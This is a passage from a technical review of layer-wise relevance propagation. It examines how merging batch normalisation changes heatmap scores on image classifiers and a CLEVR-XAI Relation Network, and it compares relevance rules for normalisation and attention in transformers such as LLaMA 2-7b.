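Excitation Backprop's localisation loss does not recur on Pascal VOC or MS COCO. In the supplement, Pahde and colleagues report that canonisation raises its mass accuracy on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.26 to 0.37 on VOC and from 0.23 to 0.30 on COCO. ImageNet's centred objects may have inflated the original heatmaps' score there, because those heatmaps were very sparse (0.85, compared with 0.55 on VOC). However, they also fine-tuned the networks for the other two datasets, which changed the weights, so the change of images is not the only possible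 cause.

### Whether Alpha2-Beta1 is simply a bad choice

Pahde and colleagues conclude from the poor scores that Alpha2-Beta1 is itself a suboptimal setting for EfficientNets. If so, it should also do badly on the original network. On EfficientNet-B0 it does not, since it has the highest faithfulness of the three methods before canonisation and the lowest afterwards. The supplement allows the same check on other data and on the larger EfficientNet-B4:

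| Faithfulness (AOPC) | Excitation Backprop | EpsilonPlus | Alpha2-Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0, Pascal VOC | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.11 |
| B0, MS COCO | 0.17 → 0.20 | 0.22 → 0.22 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| B4, ImageNet | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| B4, Pascal VOC | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.08 |

Alpha2-Beta1 has the lowest faithfulness in all five comparisons after canonisation, but in only one before it (B4 with Pascal VOC). The explanation therefore holds for canonised EfficientNets. Alpha2-Beta1 was a reasonable choice for the original B0, but fails when combined with merged BN.

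EfficientNet-B4 also shows that localisation and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. On ImageNet, canonisation raises Alpha2-Beta1's mass accuracy from 0.53 to 0.67 but lowers its faithfulness. EpsilonPlus has the lowest faithfulness of the three methods on the original B4 and the highest on the canonised one, so choosing a composite by its faithfulness on the original network would rule out the one that is most faithful after canonisation.

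Faithfulness correlation, a second faithfulness measure, is inconclusive here. It perturbs random subsets of pixels and correlates the change in output with those pixels' relevance. Its values lie between 0.00 and 0.02 for every EfficientNet and method, and on ImageNet Pahde and colleagues found that the perturbations left the networks' outputs unaffected. Region perturbation does lower the networks' output scores, but the tables have no error bars, so changes of 0.01 or 0.02 deserve little weight. The drop for Alpha2-Beta1 on B0 is much larger and appears on all three datasets.

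Merging can harm the alpha-beta rule in a way that does not apply to z-plus. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 1 and −0.5, and BN adds 2, so the output is 2.5. The relevance is also 2.5, and unmerged BN passes it through:

| Rule | BN passed through | BN merged |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus | (2.5, 0) | (0.83, 0) |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | (5, −2.5) | (1.67, −2.5) |

After merging, the positive bias absorbs two thirds of the positive share, but the negative input still receives the full −2.5. The two inputs together therefore have a relevance of −0.83, although the neuron's relevance is positive. Under this rule, the inputs' total turns negative whenever a positive merged bias exceeds the sum of the positive contributions, whereas under z-plus it shrinks but stays positive.

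This effect alone does not explain the drop, because it should also apply to VGG-16, whose faithfulness rises from 0.38 to 0.39 under Alpha2-Beta1. Depth alone does not explain it either, because ResNet-50 has as many convolutions along its main path as EfficientNet-B0 (49), and its faithfulness stays at 0.37 under Alpha2-Beta1.

EfficientNet's layers output negative values more often than those of either other network. SiLU produces small ones, and the last convolution of each block is followed by BN but no activation function. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that the alpha-beta rule assumes positive activations, and that relevance can change sign where a layer violates this assumption. The same negative values are present before canonisation, so they could at most make EfficientNet more vulnerable to the effect of merged biases. Nobody appears to have tested this.

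Because the activation is missing and the next block starts with a convolution, one linear layer still follows another after BN is merged, sometimes with a skip connection joining in between. The two convolutions cannot easily be multiplied into one, because the next block's skip connection also takes the first one's output as input. Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, knows of no formal definition of canonical form but gives a working one, in which linear layers, ReLUs and pooling layers alternate. EfficientNet does not meet this definition after merging, so "canonised" means less here than it does for VGG.

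### Why rules vary by layer

The composites in these experiments assign different rules to different layers. Researchers had adopted this practice because the heatmaps looked better, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to test it numerically. They measured localisation with VGG-16 on ImageNet and with CaffeNet, a shallower classifier, on Pascal VOC. To check that the networks rely mainly on the objects, they first covered either the object or the background with the mean colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more.

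The score is the share of positive relevance inside the bounding box, multiplied by the ratio of the image's area to the box's. An even heatmap therefore scores 1, and small objects count for more.

| Rules | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha1-beta0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Composite with alpha1-beta0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite with alpha2-beta1, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |

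(The flat rule spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.)

The two uniform rules, LRP-0 and alpha1-beta0, rank in opposite order on the two networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on VGG-16 to the network's greater depth. Alpha1-beta0 tends to mark every object in the picture, which hurts its results more on Pascal VOC because images there often show several classes. A composite limits both weaknesses by using each rule in the part of the network that suits it.

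Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the parameters of its rules. The Pascal VOC results clearly support this, since the four composites they tried score between 2.48 and 2.72 and no uniform LRP rule exceeds 2.13. The ImageNet results support it less, because switching from uniform alpha1-beta0 to the composite adds 0.09 to the score, and changing the composite's convolutional rule and input rule adds another 0.20.

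The recommended composites were developed on two networks without BN, so there was nothing to merge. Pahde and colleagues applied these composites to both original and canonised networks. This may favour the canonised ones, which more closely resemble the networks used to develop the composites.

### The grid search on VGG-13

Pahde and colleagues also varied the rule and the form of the network together. They used the gamma rule throughout a VGG-13 with BN, with a separate gamma for each of four groups of layers: convolutions 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the fully connected layers. They chose each gamma from 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10, which gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations, or 2,592 when each is tested with and without canonisation.

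To show the effect of one group, they fixed its gamma and averaged each score over all settings of the other three groups, so every plotted point is a mean of 216 settings. The main findings were:

- Only the gamma of convolutions 1–3 affects robustness.
- The gamma of the fully connected layers has the largest effect on the random logit test, which fits Kohlbrenner and colleagues' observation that alpha-beta in the upper layers makes heatmaps less specific to the class.
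- Canonisation strongly changes which gamma in convolutions 1–3 gives the best faithfulness.

The third finding means that a gamma chosen on the original network is not a safe choice for the canonised one. Pahde and colleagues do not explain the shift, but unmerged BN can make small gammas unstable. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 2 and −1.9, BN adds 1, and the relevance equals the output of 1.1. The convolution's own sum is only 0.1, and if BN passes relevance through, the gamma rule divides by a number close to that sum when gamma is small:

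| $\gamma$ | BN passed through | BN merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (22, −20.9) | (2, −1.9) |
| 1 | (2.10, −1.00) | (1.07, −0.51) |
| 10 | (1.20, −0.10) | (0.78, −0.07) |

At $\gamma = 0$, the merged network's attributions are eleven times smaller than the original's, while at $\gamma = 10$ the two are similar. An original network could therefore need a larger gamma just to avoid these extreme values. Whether this explains the shift in VGG-13 depends on how often the sums in its convolutions nearly cancel.

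When Pahde and colleagues drew heatmaps for the best and worst settings on the canonised network, large gammas in the early layers also appeared to improve the faithfulness, localisation and complexity scores by reducing noise. Otherwise, the best combination of settings differed from score to score, and the resulting heatmaps looked different.

The gamma with the best average score may not belong to the best combination. Suppose one gamma scores 0.45 with one setting of the other groups and 0.15 with five others, while a second gamma always scores 0.30. The second has the better average, 0.30 against 0.20, but the best single explanation uses the first. The averaged curves show how sensitive each score is to each group, but the individual combinations are more useful for choosing a setting.

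### Other searches for LRP settings

Bermúdez Schettino searched a finer grid in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Berlin, using VGG-16 and 50 ImageNet photographs of axolotls. For each of two composites, he varied two parameters over 16 values each. He scored the heatmaps by removing image patches in order of relevance, inpainting the gaps, and measuring the area under the curve of class scores.

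The best gamma depended on the order in which he removed patches. With a composite that uses gamma in the early layers and epsilon in later ones, it was about 0.27 when he removed the most relevant patches first and about 0.14 when he removed the least relevant first. He concludes that no setting is best for every score. However, the best heatmaps looked nearly the same, and a widely used default (gamma and epsilon both 0.25) was close to the optimum. A search may therefore gain little where good defaults exist. His VGG-16 contained no BN, so these results don't show how the best setting changes when merging alters the network.

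Such searches are rare partly because scoring is slow. In this thesis, computing explanations took about 4 seconds and evaluating them took about 5 minutes. Pahde and colleagues suggest random search or evolutionary algorithms, which need less computation than a full grid search, and *EVO-LRP* (2025) has since used an evolutionary algorithm.

### Comparing the best explanation for each form

A test that fixes the rule and then canonises the network measures what merging does under that rule. Someone who can choose the rule needs a different comparison, between the best explanation of the original network and the best explanation of the canonised one. The published ImageNet scores allow a rough version of it, by taking whichever of the three methods scores highest in each condition:

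| Network | Faithfulness, EpsilonPlus | Faithfulness, best method | Mass accuracy, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.64 → 0.76 |
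| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.70 → 0.82 |

Outside DenseNet, much of canonisation's apparent gain in faithfulness disappears when the method can be chosen freely. The gain shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01 on VGG-16 and from 0.11 to 0.04 on EfficientNet-B4, because another method already scored higher on the original network. On EfficientNet-B0, canonisation then makes almost no difference, even though it changes individual methods' scores by up to 0.09. The improvement in localisation remains on every network except B0.

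The comparison covers only three methods, all of which use z-plus or alpha-beta in the convolutions. A wider search could find better settings for either form, and the VGG-13 results suggest that these settings would differ between the two forms. The score would have to be fixed before the search, since different scores favour different settings, and each form's settings would have to be chosen on images not used in the final comparison.

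## A test with known relevant objects: Relation Networks on CLEVR-XAI

A bounding box in a photograph shows where the object is, but the network may have relied on other parts of the image. Pahde and colleagues also tested canonisation on a Relation Network, which answers questions about computer-generated scenes. In this task, the question determines which objects are relevant. Canonisation improves localisation on this model under one composite and worsens it under another, although the two composites differ only in the rules they list for the input layer.

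### Questions and masks

The scenes follow the design of CLEVR, a dataset for testing visual reasoning. Each scene shows 3 to 10 objects of varying shape, size, colour and material on a plain grey surface. The model takes a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and outputs one of 28 answers. For the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, Arras and colleagues generated 10,000 new scenes, with masks of the objects each question concerns.

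The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about an attribute of a single object, whose pixels form the mask. Its 100,000 complex questions also involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, and the right mask for these is less obvious.

CLEVR stores every question as a small program, and the masks come from the program's steps. Take the question "What colour is the cube left of the small sphere?" The program selects the small objects, keeps the sphere among them, selects everything to its left, keeps the cube, and reads its colour. The Unique mask contains only the objects that the program singles out, here the sphere and the cube. The Union mask contains every object selected at any step, including the other small objects and everything left of the sphere. (A third mask lies between these two.)

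The model takes images of 128 by 128 pixels, and at this size the masks have the following averages:

| Mask | Objects | Pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object (simple questions) | 1 | 428 | 2.6% |
| Unique (complex questions) | 2.0 | 837 | 5.1% |
| Union (complex questions) | 4.8 | 1,958 | 12.0% |
| All objects (complex questions) | 6.5 | 2,650 | 16.2% |

Pahde and colleagues use the single-object mask for simple questions and the Union mask for complex ones. (They call the first mask Unique, but it should match the single-object mask when a question is about one object.) A heatmap that covered all objects evenly, regardless of the question, would have a mass accuracy of about 0.16 on simple questions but about 0.74 on complex ones. The simple questions therefore test whether the heatmap highlights the right object, while the complex ones mostly test whether it highlights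 objects rather than background.

### What the masks assume

These masks are closer to a ground truth than bounding boxes are, because they follow the objects' outlines and the grey surface provides almost no information about the answer. Different questions about the same scene also have different masks, so heatmaps that always mark the most conspicuous object cannot score well.

Scoring heatmaps against the masks still assumes that the model uses the objects it should. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the model could infer an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask. The model can also use the wrong object. In one of their examples, it answers that a yellow ball is brown, and the LRP heatmap highlights a brown cylinder nearby. The heatmap's mass accuracy is 0, although it probably shows correctly what went wrong.

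Arras and colleagues therefore scored only correct answers. Among the complex questions, they also excluded counting questions, which the model answers less accurately, and questions about whether an object exists when the answer is no, because no object matches. Pahde and colleagues do not mention such exclusions, so the two studies' scores are only roughly comparable.

To check the masks, Arras and colleagues analysed colour questions separately, because a model can get an object's colour only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the target object whatever the question. The argument is somewhat circular, since it uses heatmaps to determine which parts of the image the model relies on, and the masks are meant for evaluating those heatmaps.

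### Merging BN in a Relation Network

The Relation Network processes the image and the question separately, then combines them. Its image encoder has four blocks, each with a convolution, a ReLU and BN, in that order. The blocks reduce the image to a 7-by-7 grid with 24 features at each position. An LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, turns the question into 128 numbers.

The model then forms pairs of grid positions to compare objects in different places. For each pair, it joins both positions' features and coordinates with the question into a list of 180 numbers. Four fully connected layers process each list, the model sums the results over all pairs, and three more layers compute scores for the 28 possible answers. The network that Arras and colleagues trained correctly answers 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones.

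BN follows the ReLU, so canonisation merges it into the next convolution, as in DenseNet but without a thresholded ReLU. The convolutions use no padding, so an ordinary bias is enough to absorb the BN shift.

The last BN layer needs more care. The next linear layer is the first fully connected one, which reads the whole list of 180 numbers, but only the image features in that list have passed through BN. Pahde and colleagues therefore split the layer's weights by position in the list, counting from 0:

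| Positions | Content | Weight after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Features at the first grid position | $w_i s_i$ |
| 24–25 | Coordinates of the first grid position | unchanged |
| 26–49 | Features at the second grid position | $w_i s_{i-26}$ |
| 50–51 | Coordinates of the second grid position | unchanged |
| 52–179 | Question | unchanged |

Here $s_c$ and $t_c$ are BN's scale and shift for channel $c$, as before. Both grid positions come from the same feature map, so each channel's scale applies to two weights, and its shift enters the bias twice:

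$$b' = b + \sum_{c=0}^{23} (w_c + w_{26+c})\, t_c$$

For example, suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 for one channel at the two positions, and a weight of 3 for a coordinate. If BN scales the channel by 0.5 and shifts it by 4, merging changes the weights to 1, −0.5 and 3, and raises the bias by $(2 - 1) \cdot 4 = 4$. If the channel's activations are 6 and 2 and the coordinate is 1, BN outputs 7 and 5, and the neuron's sum is $14 - 5 + 3 = 12$. The merged layer gives the same result, $6 - 1 + 3 + 4 = 12$.

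### Opposite results for two similar composites

Pahde and colleagues compared Excitation Backprop, which uses the z-plus rule everywhere, with LRP-Custom, which replaces it with the box rule in the first convolution. The scores without and then with canonisation are:

| Score | Excitation Backprop, simple | LRP-Custom, simple | Excitation Backprop, complex | LRP-Custom, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
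| Relevance rank accuracy, higher is better | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.63 |
| Relevance mass accuracy, higher is better | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.86 |
| Faithfulness (AOPC), higher is better | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.46 |
| Sparseness, higher is better | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |
| Average sensitivity, lower is better | 1.37 → 1.39 | 1.33 → 1.35 | 1.36 → 1.35 | 1.33 → 1.34 |
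| Random logit test, lower is better | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.99 |

They correctly report that LRP-Custom's explanations get better or stay about the same. They do not discuss Excitation Backprop, whose localisation gets worse on both kinds of question and by both scores.

Faithfulness hardly changes in any column. The random logit test is also uninformative here, since competing answers such as "red" and "blue" depend on the same object.

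The box rule alone is unlikely to explain the opposite results. Canonisation merges BN into the following layer, so it leaves the first convolution unchanged. That convolution has 3-by-3 filters, so its rule can only move relevance within a 3-by-3 window. Arras and colleagues found that the same change of input rule raised mass accuracy on simple questions from 0.80 to 0.85.

### Relevance for inactive neurons

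A more likely explanation involves the shift that BN adds after the ReLU. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 over an object and 0 over the background. BN has a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1, so it outputs 3 and 1. The next layer adds these, and we assume that its output of 4 is also its relevance. Using the z-plus rule in that layer, the activations before BN receive:

| Treatment of BN | Object | Background |
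|---|---|---|
| Relevance passed through | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary gradient | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| z-plus rule for BN | 2 | 0 |
| BN merged into the next layer | 2 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a quarter of the relevance that gets past BN goes to an inactive neuron. If the ReLU passes relevance through unchanged, as in Zennit's built-in LRP composites, this relevance continues to the background pixels. Merging prevents this because the inactive neuron then contributes nothing and the shift is part of the bias.

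This would explain LRP-Custom's pattern of gains. Weak relevance spread over the background rarely ranks among the top 428 pixels, which determine rank accuracy for an average simple question, but it can rank among the top 1,958 used for an average complex question. Removing it should therefore improve rank accuracy more on complex questions, which matches the results.

It may also account for part of the difference between the composites. Zennit's Excitation Backprop composite uses the ReLU's ordinary gradient, which is zero for an inactive neuron, so the background's share disappears there even without merging. Canonisation would then help Excitation Backprop less. The fall in its scores is still unexplained.

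Arras and colleagues had earlier tried merging BN in a Relation Network and found no improvement for LRP. This may be because, without merging, they gave BN the same rule as the convolutions. That corresponds to the third row of the table, which gives the same result as merging in this example, though the two can differ when signs are mixed. Pahde and colleagues probably used BN's ordinary gradient instead, as in the second row. With canonisation, their mass accuracy for LRP-Custom on simple questions rises from 0.75 to 0.83, close to the 0.85 that Arras and colleagues report for the same rules. Giving BN a suitable rule may therefore provide some of the measured benefit of canonisation without rewriting the network.

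### How to pool the colour channels

To pool the relevances of the three colour channels, Pahde and colleagues simply added them for the image classifiers. For the Relation Network, their main results use the sum of the squared positive relevances, and their supplement repeats the test with the largest absolute value, called max-norm:

$$R_{\text{squares}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \max(0, R_i)^2, \qquad R_{\text{max}} = \max_i |R_i|$$

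Squaring can greatly raise the mass accuracy. Suppose an object covers 10 pixels, each with relevances of (2, 1, 0), and the background covers 100 pixels, each with relevances of (0.2, 0.1, 0). Max-norm pooling gives the object and the background 20 each, so the mass accuracy is 0.50. Pooling by the sum of squares gives them 50 and 5, so the mass accuracy is 0.91. The order of the pixels is the same under both methods, so the rank accuracy does not change.

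The real heatmaps behave similarly. Rank accuracy differs by at most 0.02 between the two poolings, but mass accuracy differs a great deal:

| Questions and pooling | Excitation Backprop | LRP-Custom | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, squares | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.83 |
| Simple, max-norm | 0.56 → 0.38 | 0.34 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.46 |
| Complex, squares | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
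| Complex, max-norm | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.63 |

Canonisation changes each composite's mass accuracy in the same direction under both poolings, but the best combination of composite and network depends on the pooling. With squares, it is LRP-Custom on the canonised network, and with max-norm, it is Excitation Backprop on the original one. With a free choice of composite, canonisation therefore improves mass accuracy under squares and reduces it under max-norm. Canonisation also gives no advantage in rank accuracy, which is less sensitive to the pooling. The better composite stays at 0.70 on simple questions and falls from 0.66 to 0.63 on complex ones.

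The value of 0.83 is a share of squared relevance, so it does not mean that 83% of the relevance lies on the object. It is not comparable with the mass accuracies of the image classifiers.

Arras and colleagues tried ten pooling functions and reported the best one for each method and score. Squared pooling usually scored highest on mass accuracy, and max-norm pooling on rank accuracy. Choosing the best pooling for each method treats the methods equally but makes all their scores somewhat optimistic.

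### Invariant methods on the same test

Arras and colleagues also scored methods that satisfy implementation invariance. On simple questions they found:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z-plus, box rule at the input) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The two methods that depend on the implementation are the most accurate. Gradient times input, which is equivalent to LRP-0 in a ReLU network, does much worse than z-plus. This is true even though the score in the table is for a squared-gradient variant, which Arras and colleagues chose because it scored best. The epsilon rule in every layer also does very poorly. Integrated Gradients depends heavily on its reference image. The result above uses the average colour of the training images, and with a black image both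 scores fall to 0.27.

LRP's mass accuracy of 0.85 is far above the 0.16 of a heatmap that ignores the question, so its lead does not come from marking every object. The authors have a stake in the result, since Samek helped to develop LRP. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, he says he was "extremely happy" that it ranked among the best methods. The comparison also covers only one trained network, with four convolutional layers, so its results may not carry over to much deeper models.

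## Normalisation that depends on the input: transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, seldom use BN. Their normalisation layers divide by a quantity that depends on the input, so no fixed scaling and shift can replace them. One can fold the learned part of such a layer into the next linear layer, but the division remains. Researchers have mostly handled the division by writing new relevance rules instead of rewriting the network.

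### What folds into the next layer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and represents each token as a vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}}\, g_j + h_j, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2 + \delta}}\, g_j$$

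As in BN, $g_j$ is a learned scale, $h_j$ a learned shift and $\delta$ a small constant.

The vector (1, 7) has mean square $(1 + 49)/2 = 25$, so RMS normalisation without $\delta$ and the learned part divides it by 5 and returns (0.2, 1.4). It divides (2, 14) by 10 and returns (0.2, 1.4) again. A linear layer whose output never changed when its input doubled would have to give the same output for every input, so no fixed weights can replace RMS normalisation. Layer normalisation is even further from linear. With two components, and again without $\delta$ and the learned part, it always returns −1 for the smaller and 1 for the larger, so (1, 7) and (1, 1000) both become (−1, 1).

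The learned scale and shift are the same for every input, so they can be folded into the next layer. Suppose the scale is (5, 1) and the next neuron has weights 3 and −1. If the scaled vector is (1, 1.4), the neuron's sum is $3 - 1.4 = 1.6$. With weights 15 and −1, the neuron gets the same sum from the unscaled vector. The shift moves into the next bias, as in DenseNet. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so one could fold that too. In some transformers, such as the text model BERT, the normalised vector also feeds a skip connection, which has no weights to absorb the scale.

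This folding should have little effect on explanations. As in DenseNet, only a shift can change the relevance, and RMS normalisation has no shift. Even a shift has no effect if both layers use LRP-0 with biases in the denominator, and it has almost none under the epsilon rule, the usual choice for language models.

### Relevance that vanishes in the division

Gradient times input, which is implementation invariant and matches LRP-0 in ReLU networks, is a natural starting point for transformers. However, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that it fails at normalisation layers.

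Suppose the next neuron adds the two values 0.2 and 1.4, so its output is 1.6. Gradient times input assigns 0.168 to the first component of (1, 7) and −0.168 to the second, which sum to zero. The reason is that stretching the whole vector leaves the output unchanged, so the components' first-order effects must cancel. For layer normalisation without the learned part, Ali and colleagues prove that

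$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $y$ its output. With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance survives.

One proposal is to treat the normalisation layer's divisor as a constant while computing the explanation. The layer is then linear and LRP-0 applies, which gives (0.2, 1.4) in the example. In PyTorch, a single call to `detach()` does this by stopping the gradient from flowing through the divisor.

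*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule by approximating the division linearly around the zero vector. At zero, each output depends only on its own input component, so that component receives all of the output's relevance. The approximation is very poor. For (1, 7) and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the linear term for the first component is 1,000, while the true output is 0.2. The derivation works only because it also assigns the enormous error term to that component. The better argument for the rule is that it conserves relevance and does well in tests.

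### Giving relevance to the divisor

Treating the divisor as constant ignores the components' influence on it. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, tested an alternative on older image classifiers. Local renormalisation reduces a neuron's activation when the neurons around it are active:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

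Their rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input:

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

The leading term is what neuron $k$ would output if it alone were active, and it is assigned to that neuron. The other terms are negative for a positive $x_k$ and are assigned to the neighbours that suppressed neuron $k$. With $b = c = 1$ and two neurons that both have an activation of 1, the terms are 0.5 and −0.22. Scaling them to sum to 1 gives shares of 1.8 and −0.8, whereas treating the divisor as constant gives 1 and 0.

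To compare the two rules, Binder and colleagues replaced the most relevant pixels first with random colours and measured the area under the curve of class scores, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the Taylor rule lowered it from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon rule in the other layers and from 56.13 to 53.82 with alpha-beta. On 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs, switching to the Taylor rule changed the area as follows:

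| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 100$ | +8.47 | +5.34 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | +0.29 | −0.39 |
| z-plus | +1.98 | −1.06 |

The paper concludes that its extension clearly outperforms the original method, but on the two larger datasets this is true only for the epsilon rule with a small or moderate stabiliser. As with canonisation on EfficientNet, the benefit depends on the rules used in the rest of the network.

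An expansion at the actual input works here because the denominator contains the constant 1, so scaling the input still changes the output. In layer normalisation the only constant is the tiny $\delta$, so the same kind of expansion loses nearly all the relevance.

### Rules for attention

Attention lets each token collect information from the others. From every token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with $d$ the length of a key, they give

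$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Each row of $A$ holds one token's attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, so the token's output is a weighted average of the values. Attention contains two products of activations, with a softmax between them.

Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input does not conserve relevance here either, because the attention scores and the token vectors tend to vary together. They hold the attention weights constant too, so the values receive all the relevance and the queries and keys receive none. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It resembles the signal-takes-it-all rule for EfficientNet's gates.

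Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves out how the network chose where to attend. Their AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally among its factors. The justification comes from Shapley values: if any factor is zero, the product is zero, so no factor deserves more credit than another. For the softmax they expand at the actual input and get

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

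where $x_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ its softmax output and $R'_i$ the relevance of that output. The constant left over from the expansion absorbs the remaining relevance. They argue that the softmax really does contain such a constant, because it outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens even when all scores are zero.

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values 4 and 8, so the output is $3 + 2 = 5$, and its relevance is 5. CP-LRP assigns 3 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values, and the same amounts to the attention weights. If the scores behind these weights are 1.10 and 0, the softmax rule gives the first score $1.10 \cdot (1.5 - 0.75 \cdot 2.5) = -0.41$ and the second score 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would shift weight towards the value 4 and lower the output. The leftover constant absorbs the other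 2.91.

Rules that force the softmax to conserve all relevance can be unstable. They may assign relevance to a score of exactly zero, and the epsilon rule in the layer below then divides that relevance by almost zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, two such rules produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$ in the language model LLaMA 2-7b, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP produced relevances between −4 and 4.

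### How the rules compare in tests

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. They started from an empty input, added tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability (higher is better). The table shows film reviews (SST-2), molecules (BACE) and the mean over all nine datasets:

| Method | SST-2 | BACE | Mean |
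|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.737 |
| Divisor constant | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.777 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.783 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalisation layers, which fits the near-total loss of relevance there.

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP and other methods on larger models. For the image classifier ViT-B-16 and for LLaMA 2-7b, they removed inputs in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, which answered questions about a text, they counted how often the most relevant token was part of the answer. Higher is better throughout:

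| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, gamma | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

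On the image classifier, the rule for attention hardly matters. Replacing epsilon with gamma in the linear layers raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP, which also uses gamma there, scores only 0.13 higher. AttnLRP's advantage is much larger on LLaMA and Mixtral. Both models contain gated layers that multiply activations outside attention, and Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose among subnetworks. CP-LRP treats the gating factors and softmax weights in these layers as constants too, so the comparison on these models tests more than the attention rule.

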